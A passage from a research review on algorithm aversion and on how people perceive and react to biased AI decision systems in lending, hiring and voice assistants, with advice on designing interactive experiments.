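None of these differences is statistically significant, and two of the five are in the opposite direction to the claim. The field comparison is the most relevant, but it is also the least informative because only 21 of the 440 effects (4.8%) come from the field. Its interval is so wide that aversion could disappear or more than double outside the laboratory.

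Neither the abstract nor the repository's introduction names the test behind the claim. The claim may rest on aversion differing significantly from zero in studies without behaviour, real consequences or a field setting, but not in studies with them. That would be a weak argument, because an estimate can lose significance just because it is based on fewer studies. In field studies, for example, aversion is slightly larger than elsewhere (−0.25 against −0.21) but not significant (p = .10). The paper may instead combine several features into one measure of realism, which could reveal a pattern that the single comparisons miss. On the published comparisons, aversion might shrink a little as studies become more realistic, but this is not established.

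Other features made a clearer difference. Aversion averaged −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. It averaged −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and almost exactly zero when the alternative was a non-expert. It was also weaker in business operations and management (−0.12) than in law and public safety (−0.45). These differences could explain much of the results of the real-stakes experiments. Recruiters made the decision in the voice-agent experiment, the human alternative in Hamburg was another participant, and the warehouse algorithm handled routine operations. Vignettes of the same three situations might also have shown little or no aversion, as the warehouse experiment's own vignettes did.

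A second meta-analysis, which Qin, Lu and colleagues published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2025, also found that people's preferences depend on the task. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Coders rated each task on how capable people would think the AI was and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than a human and did not need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human, by an average of half a standard deviation.

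This meta-analysis found that people appreciated AI more in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, which contradicts the idea that vignettes exaggerate aversion. The estimates by Zehnle and colleagues show the opposite pattern, but the difference is not significant. Robots drew the most negative responses in one meta-analysis but more appreciation than other forms of AI in the other. Results that reverse with the selection of studies are fragile, and these two meta-analyses included different studies.

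Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), legal scholars who reviewed a different set of studies in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, tend to agree with Zehnle and colleagues. They cite work by Logg and Schlund in which people followed algorithmic advice more consistently when making actual judgements than when answering hypothetical questions, but they consider it an open question whether this holds in every kind of situation. It may not hold for people whom an algorithm judges, such as job applicants. Applicants want a favourable and respectful decision and have to accept the result, whereas people taking advice want the right answer and can ignore the algorithm if it seems wrong.

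Studies in this literature measure a narrow range of behaviour. They often test whether people follow a recommendation or choose a product, but seldom whether they complain, quit or sue. Studies of behaviour may also use different tasks from studies of attitudes, and a meta-analysis can adjust only for the differences its coders recorded.

Both meta-analyses found more aversion when each participant judged both a human and an AI than when each judged only one. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, the average was −0.38 when participants judged both and −0.19 when they judged one, a difference of 0.19 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.37. The evidence that judging both changes the result is therefore better than the evidence that moving from a vignette to the field does.

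### Is aversion fading?

Zehnle and colleagues also found that responses to AI had become less negative over the two decades they covered.

| Published | All responses | Beliefs, such as judgements of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

*Average d by period and type of response, from Zehnle and colleagues.*

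The change looks more like a single drop after 2019 than a steady decline, since aversion was no weaker in the 2010s than in the few studies from before 2010 (−0.33). The change was clearer for beliefs and feelings than for behaviour. In the latest period, people no longer rated AI as less competent on average, but they still acted as if they slightly preferred a human. The estimate for behaviour changed by 0.13 between the last two periods, but if the two estimates are independent, that difference is uncertain by about ±0.33, so we can't tell whether behaviour changed at all.

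*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, says that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when tools such as ChatGPT appeared. The data can't support such a precise date. The most recent studies in the meta-analysis came out in 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Because journals take time to publish, most of the experiments must have taken place before people had used it, so something else probably caused most of the drop.

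People may have grown used to algorithms in everyday life, but researchers may also have changed what they studied. Sunstein and Gaffe note growing interest in "algorithm appreciation", where people prefer an algorithm to a human. Researchers looking for cases of it would have chosen tasks that algorithms do well, and the average effect would have moved towards zero even if nobody's opinion had changed. A better test of whether opinions have changed would be to repeat one scenario, such as Lee's hiring story, with similar participants every few years.

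Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people online to evaluate answers to economic questions, varying what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This fits the idea that people now accept AI as competent, but without an earlier version of the same experiment, the study can't show that attitudes have changed. Evaluating an anonymous answer is also very different from losing a job to a program.

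Changing attitudes also make it harder to measure the effect of realism. Lee collected her data in 2016, while most of the real-stakes experiments are several years newer. Suppose aversion weakened by 0.30 in the meantime, as the averages for all responses suggest, and realism has no effect. Someone who compared an old vignette study with a new field experiment would still find 0.30 less aversion in the field, and could easily attribute the difference to realism.

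## How do people react when they meet a biased system themselves?

In the experiments with real pay or real jobs, the algorithm either treated everyone alike or made mistakes unrelated to sex or race. Fewer studies have exposed people to a system that treats groups unequally. Participants' involvement in these studies ranges from watching the system judge other people to being misunderstood or insulted by it themselves.

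### Watching a lender turn women down

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports a study in which 179 MTurk workers with the "master" qualification saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women. Participants read a prediction of whether each applicant would repay, guessed whether the prediction was right, and then learned whether the applicant had repaid. Some read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. The best guessers could earn up to $1.50 on top of a $2 fee.

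Four of the men and four of the women had repaid their loans. In the biased version, the predictor was right about every man but gave all four women who had repaid almost no chance of repaying. In the unbiased version, it also made four mistakes, two about men and two about women. The text did not mention bias, so participants had to spot it themselves.

After the tenth applicant, participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (*d* = 0.33), harder to understand (0.41) and less suitable for their own bank (0.53), although both made identical predictions. These averages combine the biased and unbiased versions. Before the first mistake, participants had rated the model and the analyst about the same.

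Mok and colleagues also conclude that biased mistakes widen the gap between model and analyst. After the first mistake, fairness ratings fell further for the model than for the analyst in the biased version (*d* = 0.43), while the difference was not significant in the unbiased version. But the first mistake came, on average, at about the second applicant, too early for anyone to have seen a pattern. The groups were also small, with about 45 people in each of the four conditions, so the difference between the biased and unbiased gaps is uncertain by about 0.6 standard deviations either way. For fairness, that difference was at most 0.32. The study is much better evidence that people rate a model lower for making mistakes than that they rate it lower still when the mistakes are sexist.

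The result does not necessarily contradict Bigman and colleagues, whose readers were less outraged by an algorithm than by a human, because the two studies asked about different things. Someone can think a model unfair and unfit for use without being angry at it, because anger depends more on whether the decision-maker seems to mean harm.

### A personal verdict and a table of error rates

Participants in the loan study had nothing to lose from the bias, but Wang, Harper and Zhu gave MTurk workers a decision about themselves. In early 2019, they told workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its master qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Participants read how the algorithm worked, saw its error rates for different groups, and had to answer quiz questions correctly before continuing. In the biased version, the error rates were 10.7%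 for women and 2.6% for men, and 0.7% for white people and at least 5.8% for every other racial group listed. In the unbiased version, all the rates were between 6.2% and 6.5%.

Participants then entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their record, and learned whether they had passed. The result was random. Those who failed rated the process 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by only 0.40 points.

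A personal setback mattered more than twice as much as bias against groups, at least for these two treatments, but the ratio depends on how strong each treatment was. The researchers tried only one set of unequal error rates, and a table in which the algorithm was wrong about half of all women might have produced a much larger effect. They also acknowledge that the table didn't say whether the errors helped or hurt the people concerned. Participants learned their own result after reading the table, just before giving their ratings.

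Failing lowered fairness ratings even among people who had predicted that they would fail (*p* = .02). The algorithm's decision matched their prediction, so people who fail might call a process unfair partly, but not only, because they think it got them wrong.

The researchers adjusted the results for participants' predictions, which causes a small problem for the analysis. Participants made these predictions after seeing the error rates, and one woman over 54 wrote that her sex and age put her at a disadvantage with this system. If the biased table made some people expect to fail, the adjustment could hide part of the effect of bias.

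The effect of the table also depended heavily on who had built the algorithm. When an outside company built it, unequal error rates lowered perceived fairness by about 1.07 points, as much as failing did. When the organisation's own staff built it, the effect was close to zero. These figures come from the reported regression, with the other details of the description held at their baseline. Hardly any of the versions that participants read therefore had an effect close to the average of 0.40. The researchers suggest that people assume an internal team has good reasons for unequal error rates, such as higher overall accuracy.

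Women did not react more strongly than men to the biased table, even though it showed an error rate four times as high for women. The difference between the sexes was 0.10 points, plus or minus about 0.5. People in the group that a system treats worse evidently don't necessarily respond more strongly to statistics about it.

We don't know how many participants believed the verdict, because the researchers don't report asking them. The request for a worker ID made the verdict plausible, and the researchers revealed the deception only at the end. They suggest, however, that some participants may have doubted the account of how the algorithm was developed. If some also doubted the verdict, the effect of a real rejection could be larger than one point. The experiment also had no group that only imagined failing, so we can't tell whether a vignette would have produced the same result.

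Personal outcomes also mattered in other experiments. *Automated Decision-Making Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, 2024) summarises experiments in which participants received scores for their trustworthiness. When the system didn't explain its scores, participants' views of its legitimacy depended on how well they themselves had scored. Explaining the scores increased discrimination by other participants against people with low scores, an effect that a vignette with a single reader could not have revealed.

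### Those who choose the algorithm and those it rejects

Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, simulated a small MTurk job, labelling dog pictures by breed. They recruited 114 "selectors" to recommend a hiring algorithm and 1,404 workers to apply for the job. There were three algorithms, each using more information about applicants than the last.

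| | Information used | Stated accuracy (small differences) | Stated accuracy (large differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Performance at labelling dogs | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| Algorithm 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Algorithm 3 | The same, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

*From Estornell and colleagues. Some workers saw no accuracy figures.*

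The algorithms did not exist, and the researchers hired workers at random. Those hired labelled three more pictures for an extra 50 cents. All workers then rated the process and received a final dollar, which they could share with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm.

Selectors preferred the more accurate algorithm in each pair and judged Algorithm 3 the fairest. In a pilot survey, 50 other people had rated parents' occupation and income among the least relevant facts for this job, and their fairness ratings closely followed their relevance ratings. Selectors apparently concluded from the higher accuracy that the information was relevant.

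Workers judged the algorithms differently from selectors. Those who got the job were nearly indifferent between the algorithms. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures gave higher ratings to the algorithms that used more than performance, but they did not clearly prefer Algorithm 3 to Algorithm 2. Part of the difference between selectors and workers may come from the questions, because selectors said which of two algorithms was fairer, whereas workers rated their experience with one.

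Workers' willingness to share money also didn't match their ratings. Rejected workers who saw no accuracy figures rated the three algorithms about equally, but fewer of them shared their dollar if the algorithm had used their parents' occupation and income. They seem to have resented something the ratings didn't measure. Hired workers, by contrast, were much happier with the process than rejected ones but no more likely to share. How people treat the person responsible is therefore a separate reaction from how fair they say the process was.

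The researchers left out race and gender to avoid legal complications, so the closest thing to group bias here is the algorithm's use of eyesight, age and family background. Workers with poor eyesight gave ratings about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers, a bigger difference than between rejected and hired workers. Older workers and workers from poorer families showed no such drop. Poor eyesight may also have made the pictures hard to label, which would annoy people whatever the algorithm did. The researchers couldn't check whether workers with poor eyesight were just as unhappy under Algorithm 1, which ignored eyesight, because they didn't ask the workers in that group about their eyesight.

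### Choosing another decider

Some people can avoid a system they expect to be biased. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) had online workers perform tasks and then choose whether an algorithm or another participant acting as manager would decide whether to hire them or a rival. Workers chose the algorithm more often when they knew it did not use gender to predict their performance.

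This is a better measure of aversion to bias than a fairness rating, because workers' choice of decider had consequences for them. But it doesn't separate principle from self-interest. A worker might reject gender as a criterion because she thinks using it is wrong, or because it would lower her own chances. One way to distinguish these motives is to look at workers whom the gender information would have helped. If they also switched to the algorithm once it ignored gender, self-interest could hardly be the reason.

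The result may not hold for newer systems. Irlenbusch and coauthors studied hiring by language models in an experiment registered in November 2024 and found no effects of gender transparency. The two experiments used different kinds of AI, so they don't directly contradict each other. People may expect a language model to infer an applicant's gender from the text even if nobody states it, so leaving gender out may reassure them less.

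### Being misheard

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) studied a voice assistant that keeps failing to understand the user, a situation closer to everyday life than the verdicts and choices in the studies above. Earlier research had found that speech recognition from five large companies got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans.

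Wenzel and colleagues recruited 54 Black and 54 white regular users of voice technology through Craigslist for a session on Zoom. They told participants that they would be testing a new assistant that was ready for market, but a researcher chose each reply from a prepared list and a computer voice read it out. A random half of participants heard five wrong replies to 14 requests. For example, when asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, the assistant played Adele's song of that name, and it set a 13-second timer instead of a 30-second one. The other half heard one wrong reply rather than none, because people in the pilot studies had doubted that a perfect assistant was real.

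| Rating of the assistant | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 | 4.46 |
| White participants | 4.77 | 5.06 |

*Averages from Wenzel and colleagues. Higher is better.*

The errors lowered Black participants' opinion of the assistant by nearly one standard deviation, while white participants' opinion did not change significantly. Black participants who heard more errors also felt more self-conscious, were in a worse mood and had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their group, but white participants showed none of these reactions.

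The assistant made the same mistakes for everyone and nobody mentioned race, so the experiment did not test how people react to learning that a system is biased. It found that identical failures can do unequal harm, which suggests that equal error rates would not make the harm equal. Wenzel suggests in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek To Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* that Black people are misunderstood more often in daily life and that these experiences build up. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers could randomly assign errors but not race, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

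*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) found a similar reaction in written accounts by speakers of dialects that speech recognition handles badly. They knew the systems weren't designed for them, yet they often took the failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. This reaction is hard to study with a vignette, because someone who reads that an assistant misunderstands Black users can say how unfair that is but hasn't experienced a failure that could make them feel inadequate. The usual scales might also mislead, since people who blame themselves may not rate the system as especially unfair.

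### Provoking a chatbot on purpose

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, exposed people to open prejudice from real AI systems. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans stereotype as less able. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini produce insulting content about people like themselves, and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

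| Measure | Change after the task | Size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive mood | No significant change | – |

*From Kim and colleagues.*

The study had no control group, so the chatbots' answers may not have caused all of these effects. Participants spent 45 minutes thinking up insults about their own education and rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10. Doing the same exercise without a chatbot might also have made them feel worse. But the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the effects could be larger among all people who face this stereotype.

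Participants also said the work gave them a sense of agency, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. Their role may explain why their individual self-esteem held up while that of Wenzel's Black participants fell. The Korean participants were testing the machine, so an insulting answer counted as a success. Someone whose assistant keeps asking them to repeat themselves doesn't have that reason to attribute the failure to the machine.

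### Taking part or listening in

To find out whether experience changes people's reactions, researchers need to compare people who go through an encounter with others who only read or hear about it. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. In its interactive study, 24 native English speakers on Prolific read questions aloud to a voice assistant, and software sometimes converted their voice to one with a different accent or gender. In its observational study, 19 others listened to recorded conversations. Both groups heard a mix of replies that two evaluators had classified as harmless or potentially concerning.

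When the replies were harmless, people who spoke through a converted voice rated the assistant about half a point more acceptable and trustworthy on a five-point scale than observers did. When the replies were concerning, the two groups did not differ significantly overall, but the study had so few people that it could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

The exception was a concerning reply to someone looking for a home to rent. On a five-point scale, participants with a converted voice rated its acceptability at 1.17 on average, compared with 3.44 among observers. The gap is large, but these averages could have come from as few as six ratings in the first group and nine in the second, and the researchers found it by looking through the topics one by one. The result is a good reason to run a larger study about housing, but it is too weak to support any conclusion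 about experience in general.

Participants with a converted voice also held the AI less responsible than observers did (2.40 against 3.31). This fits the self-blame that Liang and Wassink describe, although these participants were only borrowing another person's voice. The researchers ran the two studies separately and do not report assigning people to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

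| Study | What participants did | What they could gain or lose | Matched group that read or watched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mok and colleagues | Watched predictions about others | Bonus for good guesses | No |
| Wang, Harper and Zhu | Received a pass or fail | A valuable qualification, supposedly | No |
| Estornell and colleagues | Applied for a small job | 50 cents | No, only a pilot survey in general terms |
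| Dargnies and colleagues | Chose who would decide on hiring | Being hired | No |
| Wenzel and colleagues | Talked to a faulty assistant | No money beyond the fee | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Provoked a chatbot | No money beyond the fee | No |
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | Talked to an assistant, or listened | No money beyond the fee | Yes, but probably not randomly assigned |

Except in the last study, readers have to compare results across papers to learn what realism adds. Such comparisons can easily mislead. For example, Lima and colleagues' vignettes stated that the algorithm favoured privileged groups, while Wang, Harper and Zhu showed a table of percentages. If the penalty for bias differed between the two studies, how the bias was presented could explain the difference as well as the personal verdict could.

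### Do people notice the bias?

A worker who has been rejected once can suspect bias but can't establish it, and even someone who sees many of a biased system's decisions may not have enough evidence to detect it. In the biased table, the error rates are 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, an observer would need to see roughly 145 decisions about each group and know which of them were wrong.

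The bias in the loan study was much more blatant, since the predictor was wrong about every woman who had repaid. Even so, few participants mentioned it when asked for their thoughts at the end. Two coders agreed that 12 comments complained of unfairness, eight about the model and four about the analyst, and at least one of these came from someone who had seen the unbiased version. So at most 11 of the roughly 88 people who saw the biased predictions mentioned the bias. Two others praised the biased analyst as fair. Many participants wrote nothing useful, so some may have noticed the pattern without reporting it. A direct question, such as whether the predictor treated any group worse, would have shown how many noticed.

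People also see bias that isn't there. In the voice study, the researchers assigned replies to voices at random, so a voice's gender could not have affected the replies it received. Yet one participant wrote that the AI had been gentler because of a more feminine voice, and another that it took male voices more seriously. These guesses are reasonable for anyone who has heard only a few conversations, but they mean that researchers can't measure how well people notice bias just by counting those who report it. Researchers also need to know how often people report bias when using an unbiased system, which requires a comparison group.

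People's attitudes to AI may affect whether they notice that a system is biased. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, surveyed 2,784 people on Prolific about their attitudes to AI, then asked them to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Sceptics caught more of the errors, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic traits did. The errors did not favour any group, so the result may not apply to discrimination. If it does, people who like AI would complain less about a biased system both because they miss more of its mistakes and because they mind them less.

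People who don't notice a system's bias may absorb it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that interacting with biased AI can amplify people's own biases. Researchers can measure this without asking about fairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with AI recommendations, some of them highly biased, and the researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the AI. Someone could follow such a system's advice without noticing a problem, or even after rating it unfair.

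### Quitting, slacking and complaining

Participants in these studies could do little about unfair treatment apart from choosing an algorithm or sharing a dollar. In most of the studies, the session ended soon after the ratings. One of Kim's participants asked to stop ten minutes early, but that is weak evidence of how many people would leave a job.

Ruebeck (2025), in *Reducing perceptions of discrimination*, designed a work experiment to measure how workers respond when they perceive discrimination. It compares three ways of assigning jobs that differ in how much room they leave for discrimination. The groups differ only in what they believe about how they got their job, so a difference in behaviour can't be due to the job itself. Besides asking whether workers perceive discrimination, Ruebeck records how hard and how well they work, whether they stay, how they treat their managers, and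 whether they would work for the employer again. Employers probably care more about these outcomes than about a fairness score, and a disappointed worker may find it easier to slow down than to protest.

The largest gap is in research on appeals. None of the studies in the table let participants contest a decision, so they don't show how many people would. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *When Fairness Feels Different* describes a study in which managers who relied on algorithms treated participants measurably unfairly. The researchers then asked participants whether they felt betrayed and would like to take action against the manager. Participants experienced the unfair treatment themselves, but they only said whether they would like to act, and the harassment experiment showed that such statements can differ greatly from what people do.

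The number of complaints would also depend on how much work complaining takes. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected the AI less often when doing so took extra effort, and were more likely to accept its wrong suggestions. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reliably help. Their participants were checking emissions figures, and people might try harder to overturn their own rejection. But a company that makes applicants fill in a long form to appeal may receive few appeals even if many applicants think its system is biased.

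## When is a vignette enough, and how is an interactive study built?

The choice of design depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. A short survey can support a claim about opinions, such as "Most adults think software shouldn't reject job applicants." It can't establish a claim about behaviour, such as "Women stop applying to a company after its software marks them down," however many people answer it. Interactive studies cost more and create problems of their own, so it makes sense to use the cheapest design that can support the claim.

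| Claim | Cheapest adequate design | Who should take part |
|---|---|---|
| The public objects to a policy | Short vignette | A probability sample |
| Some feature of a decision makes it seem less fair | Several vignettes with details varied at random | Attentive crowdworkers, unless the feature is likely to divide people |
| People whom a system disadvantages avoid it, quit or complain | Interactive study with something at stake | Members of the disadvantaged group |
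| Reactions grow or fade with use | Repeated decisions over several rounds or weeks | Members of the disadvantaged group who are likely to return |
| A new system will have a certain effect at a particular employer or court | Field experiment in that place | The people whom the system will affect |

A vignette suits claims about public opinion because most voters, like the study's participants, know a policy only from a description. Letting participants try a simulated hiring tool first could make the estimate worse, since they would then know more about the tool than the public does. The money for building the simulation is better spent on a probability sample, because the percentage who object depends on who answers.

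Vignettes also suit questions about causes, because a researcher can change one detail and keep the rest the same. *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (2022) used them to study how scheduling software should handle conflicting requests from staff. In a working hospital, people who get the shift they want will probably like whatever procedure produced it. The vignettes let the researchers test the procedure separately from its result. Vignette studies can recruit people from the occupation they are about. The team recruited 94 healthcare workers, with an average of 16 years' experience, through social media, personal networks and about fifty healthcare institutions.

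In other cases, a vignette is the only practical option. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* used vignettes partly because researchers can't control how people use AI in their own writing.

Studies can't establish how affected people behave by asking what they would do, as the harassment experiment showed. To show change over time, studies need repeated decisions. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants belonged to a "red" or "blue" group and repeatedly applied for loans from an AI model that treated the groups fairly or unfairly. Between rounds, they could try to improve their qualifications or leave. In one version, people facing the fair model stayed for seven rounds on average, and unfairness had no reliable effect on how long people stayed, how often they tried to improve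 or how fair they thought the model was. Seven rounds can show whether people give up quickly, but not what happens after months of rejections.

A vignette can also be a cheap first stage. Ruebeck planned an experiment in which Prolific workers would really miss out on a better-paid task. To predict how many would perceive discrimination if a manager who knew their race and gender turned them down, Ruebeck first described the situation to a pilot sample as a hypothetical scenario. The predictions ranged from 10% of white men to 70% of Black and Asian women. Weighted by the make-up of the eventual sample, without white men, they average about 43%. In the experiment, the figure was 40%, according to Ruebeck's plan for a second experiment, *Reducing perceptions of discrimination (follow-up to AEARCTR-0009592)* (2023). The pilot may have asked the question differently, so the match could be partly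 luck. Still, vignettes may be better at predicting how many people suspect discrimination than what they do about it.

### Video, role play and scripted conversations

Researchers have several options between a page of text and a working system. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) describes the range in robot research, where participants may read a description, look at photographs, watch a video, use a simulation or work beside a real machine.

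The best option depends on what the written vignette leaves out. Video helps if readers can't picture the situation, for example because the decision depends on an applicant's tone of voice. But it doesn't give viewers anything to lose, and it didn't improve people's predictions in Kawakami's waiting-room study.

Role play gives participants something to do. They might apply for a job as an invented character and be rejected, knowing throughout that the job doesn't exist. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) uses a related method, putting short scenarios about bias into a conversation with an AI. The researchers reason that this keeps the control and ethical safety of a vignette while making the exchange more realistic. In a hiring study, a scripted chatbot could ask every participant the same interview questions and then reject them all. Participants would spend effort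 and wait for an answer, but they would still lose nothing by being rejected.

### A task worth judging and a bias people can see

To study whether women become less willing to apply for jobs after encountering a program that marks women down, a researcher needs a task on which a program can plausibly judge people. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) provides a good example. Its 1,191 British participants did timed sums and then wrote a short job application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. Other participants, acting as employers, scored the applications from 1 to 10, as did OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

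Candidates then chose between a certain £4 and applying for the job, which paid £16 to the best of four candidates and nothing to the others. They chose four times, once each for a human evaluator, an AI evaluator and two combinations of human and AI. Someone who cares only about average winnings should apply if she puts her chance of coming first above 25%, since 0.25 × £16 = £4. Her choice therefore reflects how she expects the evaluator to treat her, but also her appetite for risk, which the team measured separately.

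Irlenbusch and colleagues did not build a bias into the evaluation, so our researcher has to add one. She could have the program subtract two points from every woman's score. She could also use a bias that arises from real data, as *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* did. That experiment's program predicted how many exercises a worker would solve in a final task from two earlier ones:

predicted score = 0.33 × task 1 + 0.39 × task 2 − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6

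The formula gave a man a prediction 0.35 exercises lower than it gave a woman with the same results. Because the formula was real, the team could print it for one group of participants without deceiving anyone.

Most applicants never see a program's formula, and a woman can learn almost nothing from one rejection about how the program treats women. Ruebeck's design gave rejected workers some evidence by showing them three people whom the same manager or algorithm had chosen before. In some conditions, it also showed those people's race and gender. In the hiring study, a results page could list twelve applicants with their test results and the program's scores, so that participants could compare men and women who did equally well on the test.

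The control group uses the same site and sees a list of the same length, but in this list men and women with equal test results get equal scores. Keeping participants' own outcomes equal is harder because a biased program rejects more women, and people who fail rate a process as less fair (by about one point on a seven-point scale in Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment). If the bias raised women's rejection rate from 50% to 70%, the extra rejections would lower women's average fairness rating by about 0.2 points even if nobody noticed the bias.

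That drop should be counted if the question is how using the program changes women's opinion of the company. To isolate the response to the bias itself, the researcher has to reject the same share of women in both conditions. Wang and colleagues did this by assigning passes and fails at random. Ruebeck had every mechanism evaluate every worker, so the comparison could be limited to workers whom all the mechanisms would have rejected.

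### Paying for the verdict

The payment should make the verdict matter without changing the behaviour under study. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI. Researchers paid bonuses in 52 of them, but only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results, and eight didn't mention pay at all. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

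Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide what the payment is for, then set the base pay, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the payment, and consider how it may have affected the results. Their framework is for studies in which participants make the decisions, so it needs some adapting for studies in which a program evaluates the participants. In the hiring study, the bonus is meant to make rejection cost participants money. The base pay should be fair without the bonus, partly because everyone deserves fair pay and partly because participants who feel underpaid may direct their resentment at the program.

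Kaur and colleagues also considered whether a study of people's reliance on AI should pay them for relying on it appropriately. They decided against it because the study was meant to show how people behaved without that encouragement. The hiring study shouldn't pay people for spotting the bias either, because payment would make them look for it. It could pay a small bonus for understanding the instructions, including the rules about pay. Only five of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers had explained payment to participants.

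Nobody knows how large the bonus has to be. Among the studies in the review that varied the amount, one found that rewards affected over-reliance on AI, while another found that the stakes did not affect trust in a model. The framework is also untested, since Kaur and colleagues applied it to two published studies without rerunning them. The researcher could test whether the amount matters by randomly offering some participants £1 and others £8. If the bias had the same effect at both amounts, the result would be somewhat more likely to hold for larger stakes, though it might not hold for a salary.

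Paying for one decision chosen at random helps keep a large prize affordable. Irlenbusch and colleagues could offer £16 while paying candidates an average of £5.98. Because only one decision counted, candidates also couldn't play safe in one round to make up for a gamble in another.

### What participants do, notice and believe

After the verdict, participants need opportunities to act. The researcher can offer a second job with the same program and record who applies. She can also add an appeal button with a five-minute form, have a person read the appeals, and record how many participants start and finish one.

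Ruebeck measured several other kinds of behaviour. Workers had to proofread six paragraphs but could do up to eighteen for extra pay, so the number they completed showed how willing they were to keep working. They could share a $20 bonus with the manager who had turned them down, or give up some pay to choose a different one. In the follow-up, workers had to say at which rates, from 10 cents to a dollar per paragraph, they would agree to another evaluation by the same manager or algorithm. Some of these choices would take effect, so workers who overstated the pay they needed could lose work. If women demanded 20 cents more per paragraph from a biased evaluator than from a fair one, the difference would show how much they minded the bias in money terms.

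Question order matters because direct questions about discrimination can reveal the study's topic before workers have acted, so Ruebeck originally planned to put them last. An open question can come earlier. In the follow-up, rejected workers say what would have had to be different about their profile, and they count as perceiving discrimination if they mention race, gender or another demographic trait.

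In the first experiment, about 20% of workers perceived discrimination by an algorithm that had no information about race or gender. This result is hard to interpret because they may have misunderstood how the algorithm worked, or they may have understood that a program can discriminate without such information. The follow-up therefore adds questions about how the evaluation worked and gives participants a chance to win 25 cents for each correct answer.

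The researcher should also ask whether participants believed that a program had scored them, just before telling them the truth. She shouldn't drop the doubters, or those who missed the bias, because the condition may have affected who they are. She can instead keep everyone and rescale the result:

effect of noticing = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share who perceive bias

Suppose that 60% of women perceive bias in the biased condition and 10% in the control, and that the biased condition lowers willingness to apply by 0.3 standard deviations. Dividing 0.3 by the difference in perception, 0.5, gives an estimated reduction of 0.6 standard deviations among women who would perceive bias in the biased condition but not in the control. This assumes that the biased condition changes behaviour only by making people perceive bias. The assumption often fails when a study compares a human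 with an algorithm, because people may dislike algorithms for other reasons. Ruebeck planned to use a version of this method, called two-stage least squares, only for the groups with human managers.

### Recruiting the people at risk

Most participants should belong to the group that the bias harms. White men did not perceive discrimination in Ruebeck's first experiment, so Ruebeck planned to recruit only women of any race and men from racial minorities for the follow-up. By then, all the available and willing minority workers on Prolific had already taken part, except for newcomers to the platform, and Ruebeck expected a sample of mainly white women. A researcher who needs several hundred Black women may have to work with community groups or professional associations, as the study of healthcare workers did with hospitals. Race and gender are best collected in a separate survey weeks earlier,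 so that the questions don't give away the topic.

These studies are most likely to hurt the people whose reactions matter most. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024) combined 73 experiments with 12,097 participants. According to a summary on idw, a German science news service, sexism considerably impaired women's mental health, and racism did the same to ethnic minorities. Discrimination had no measurable effect on people who rarely face it in everyday life.

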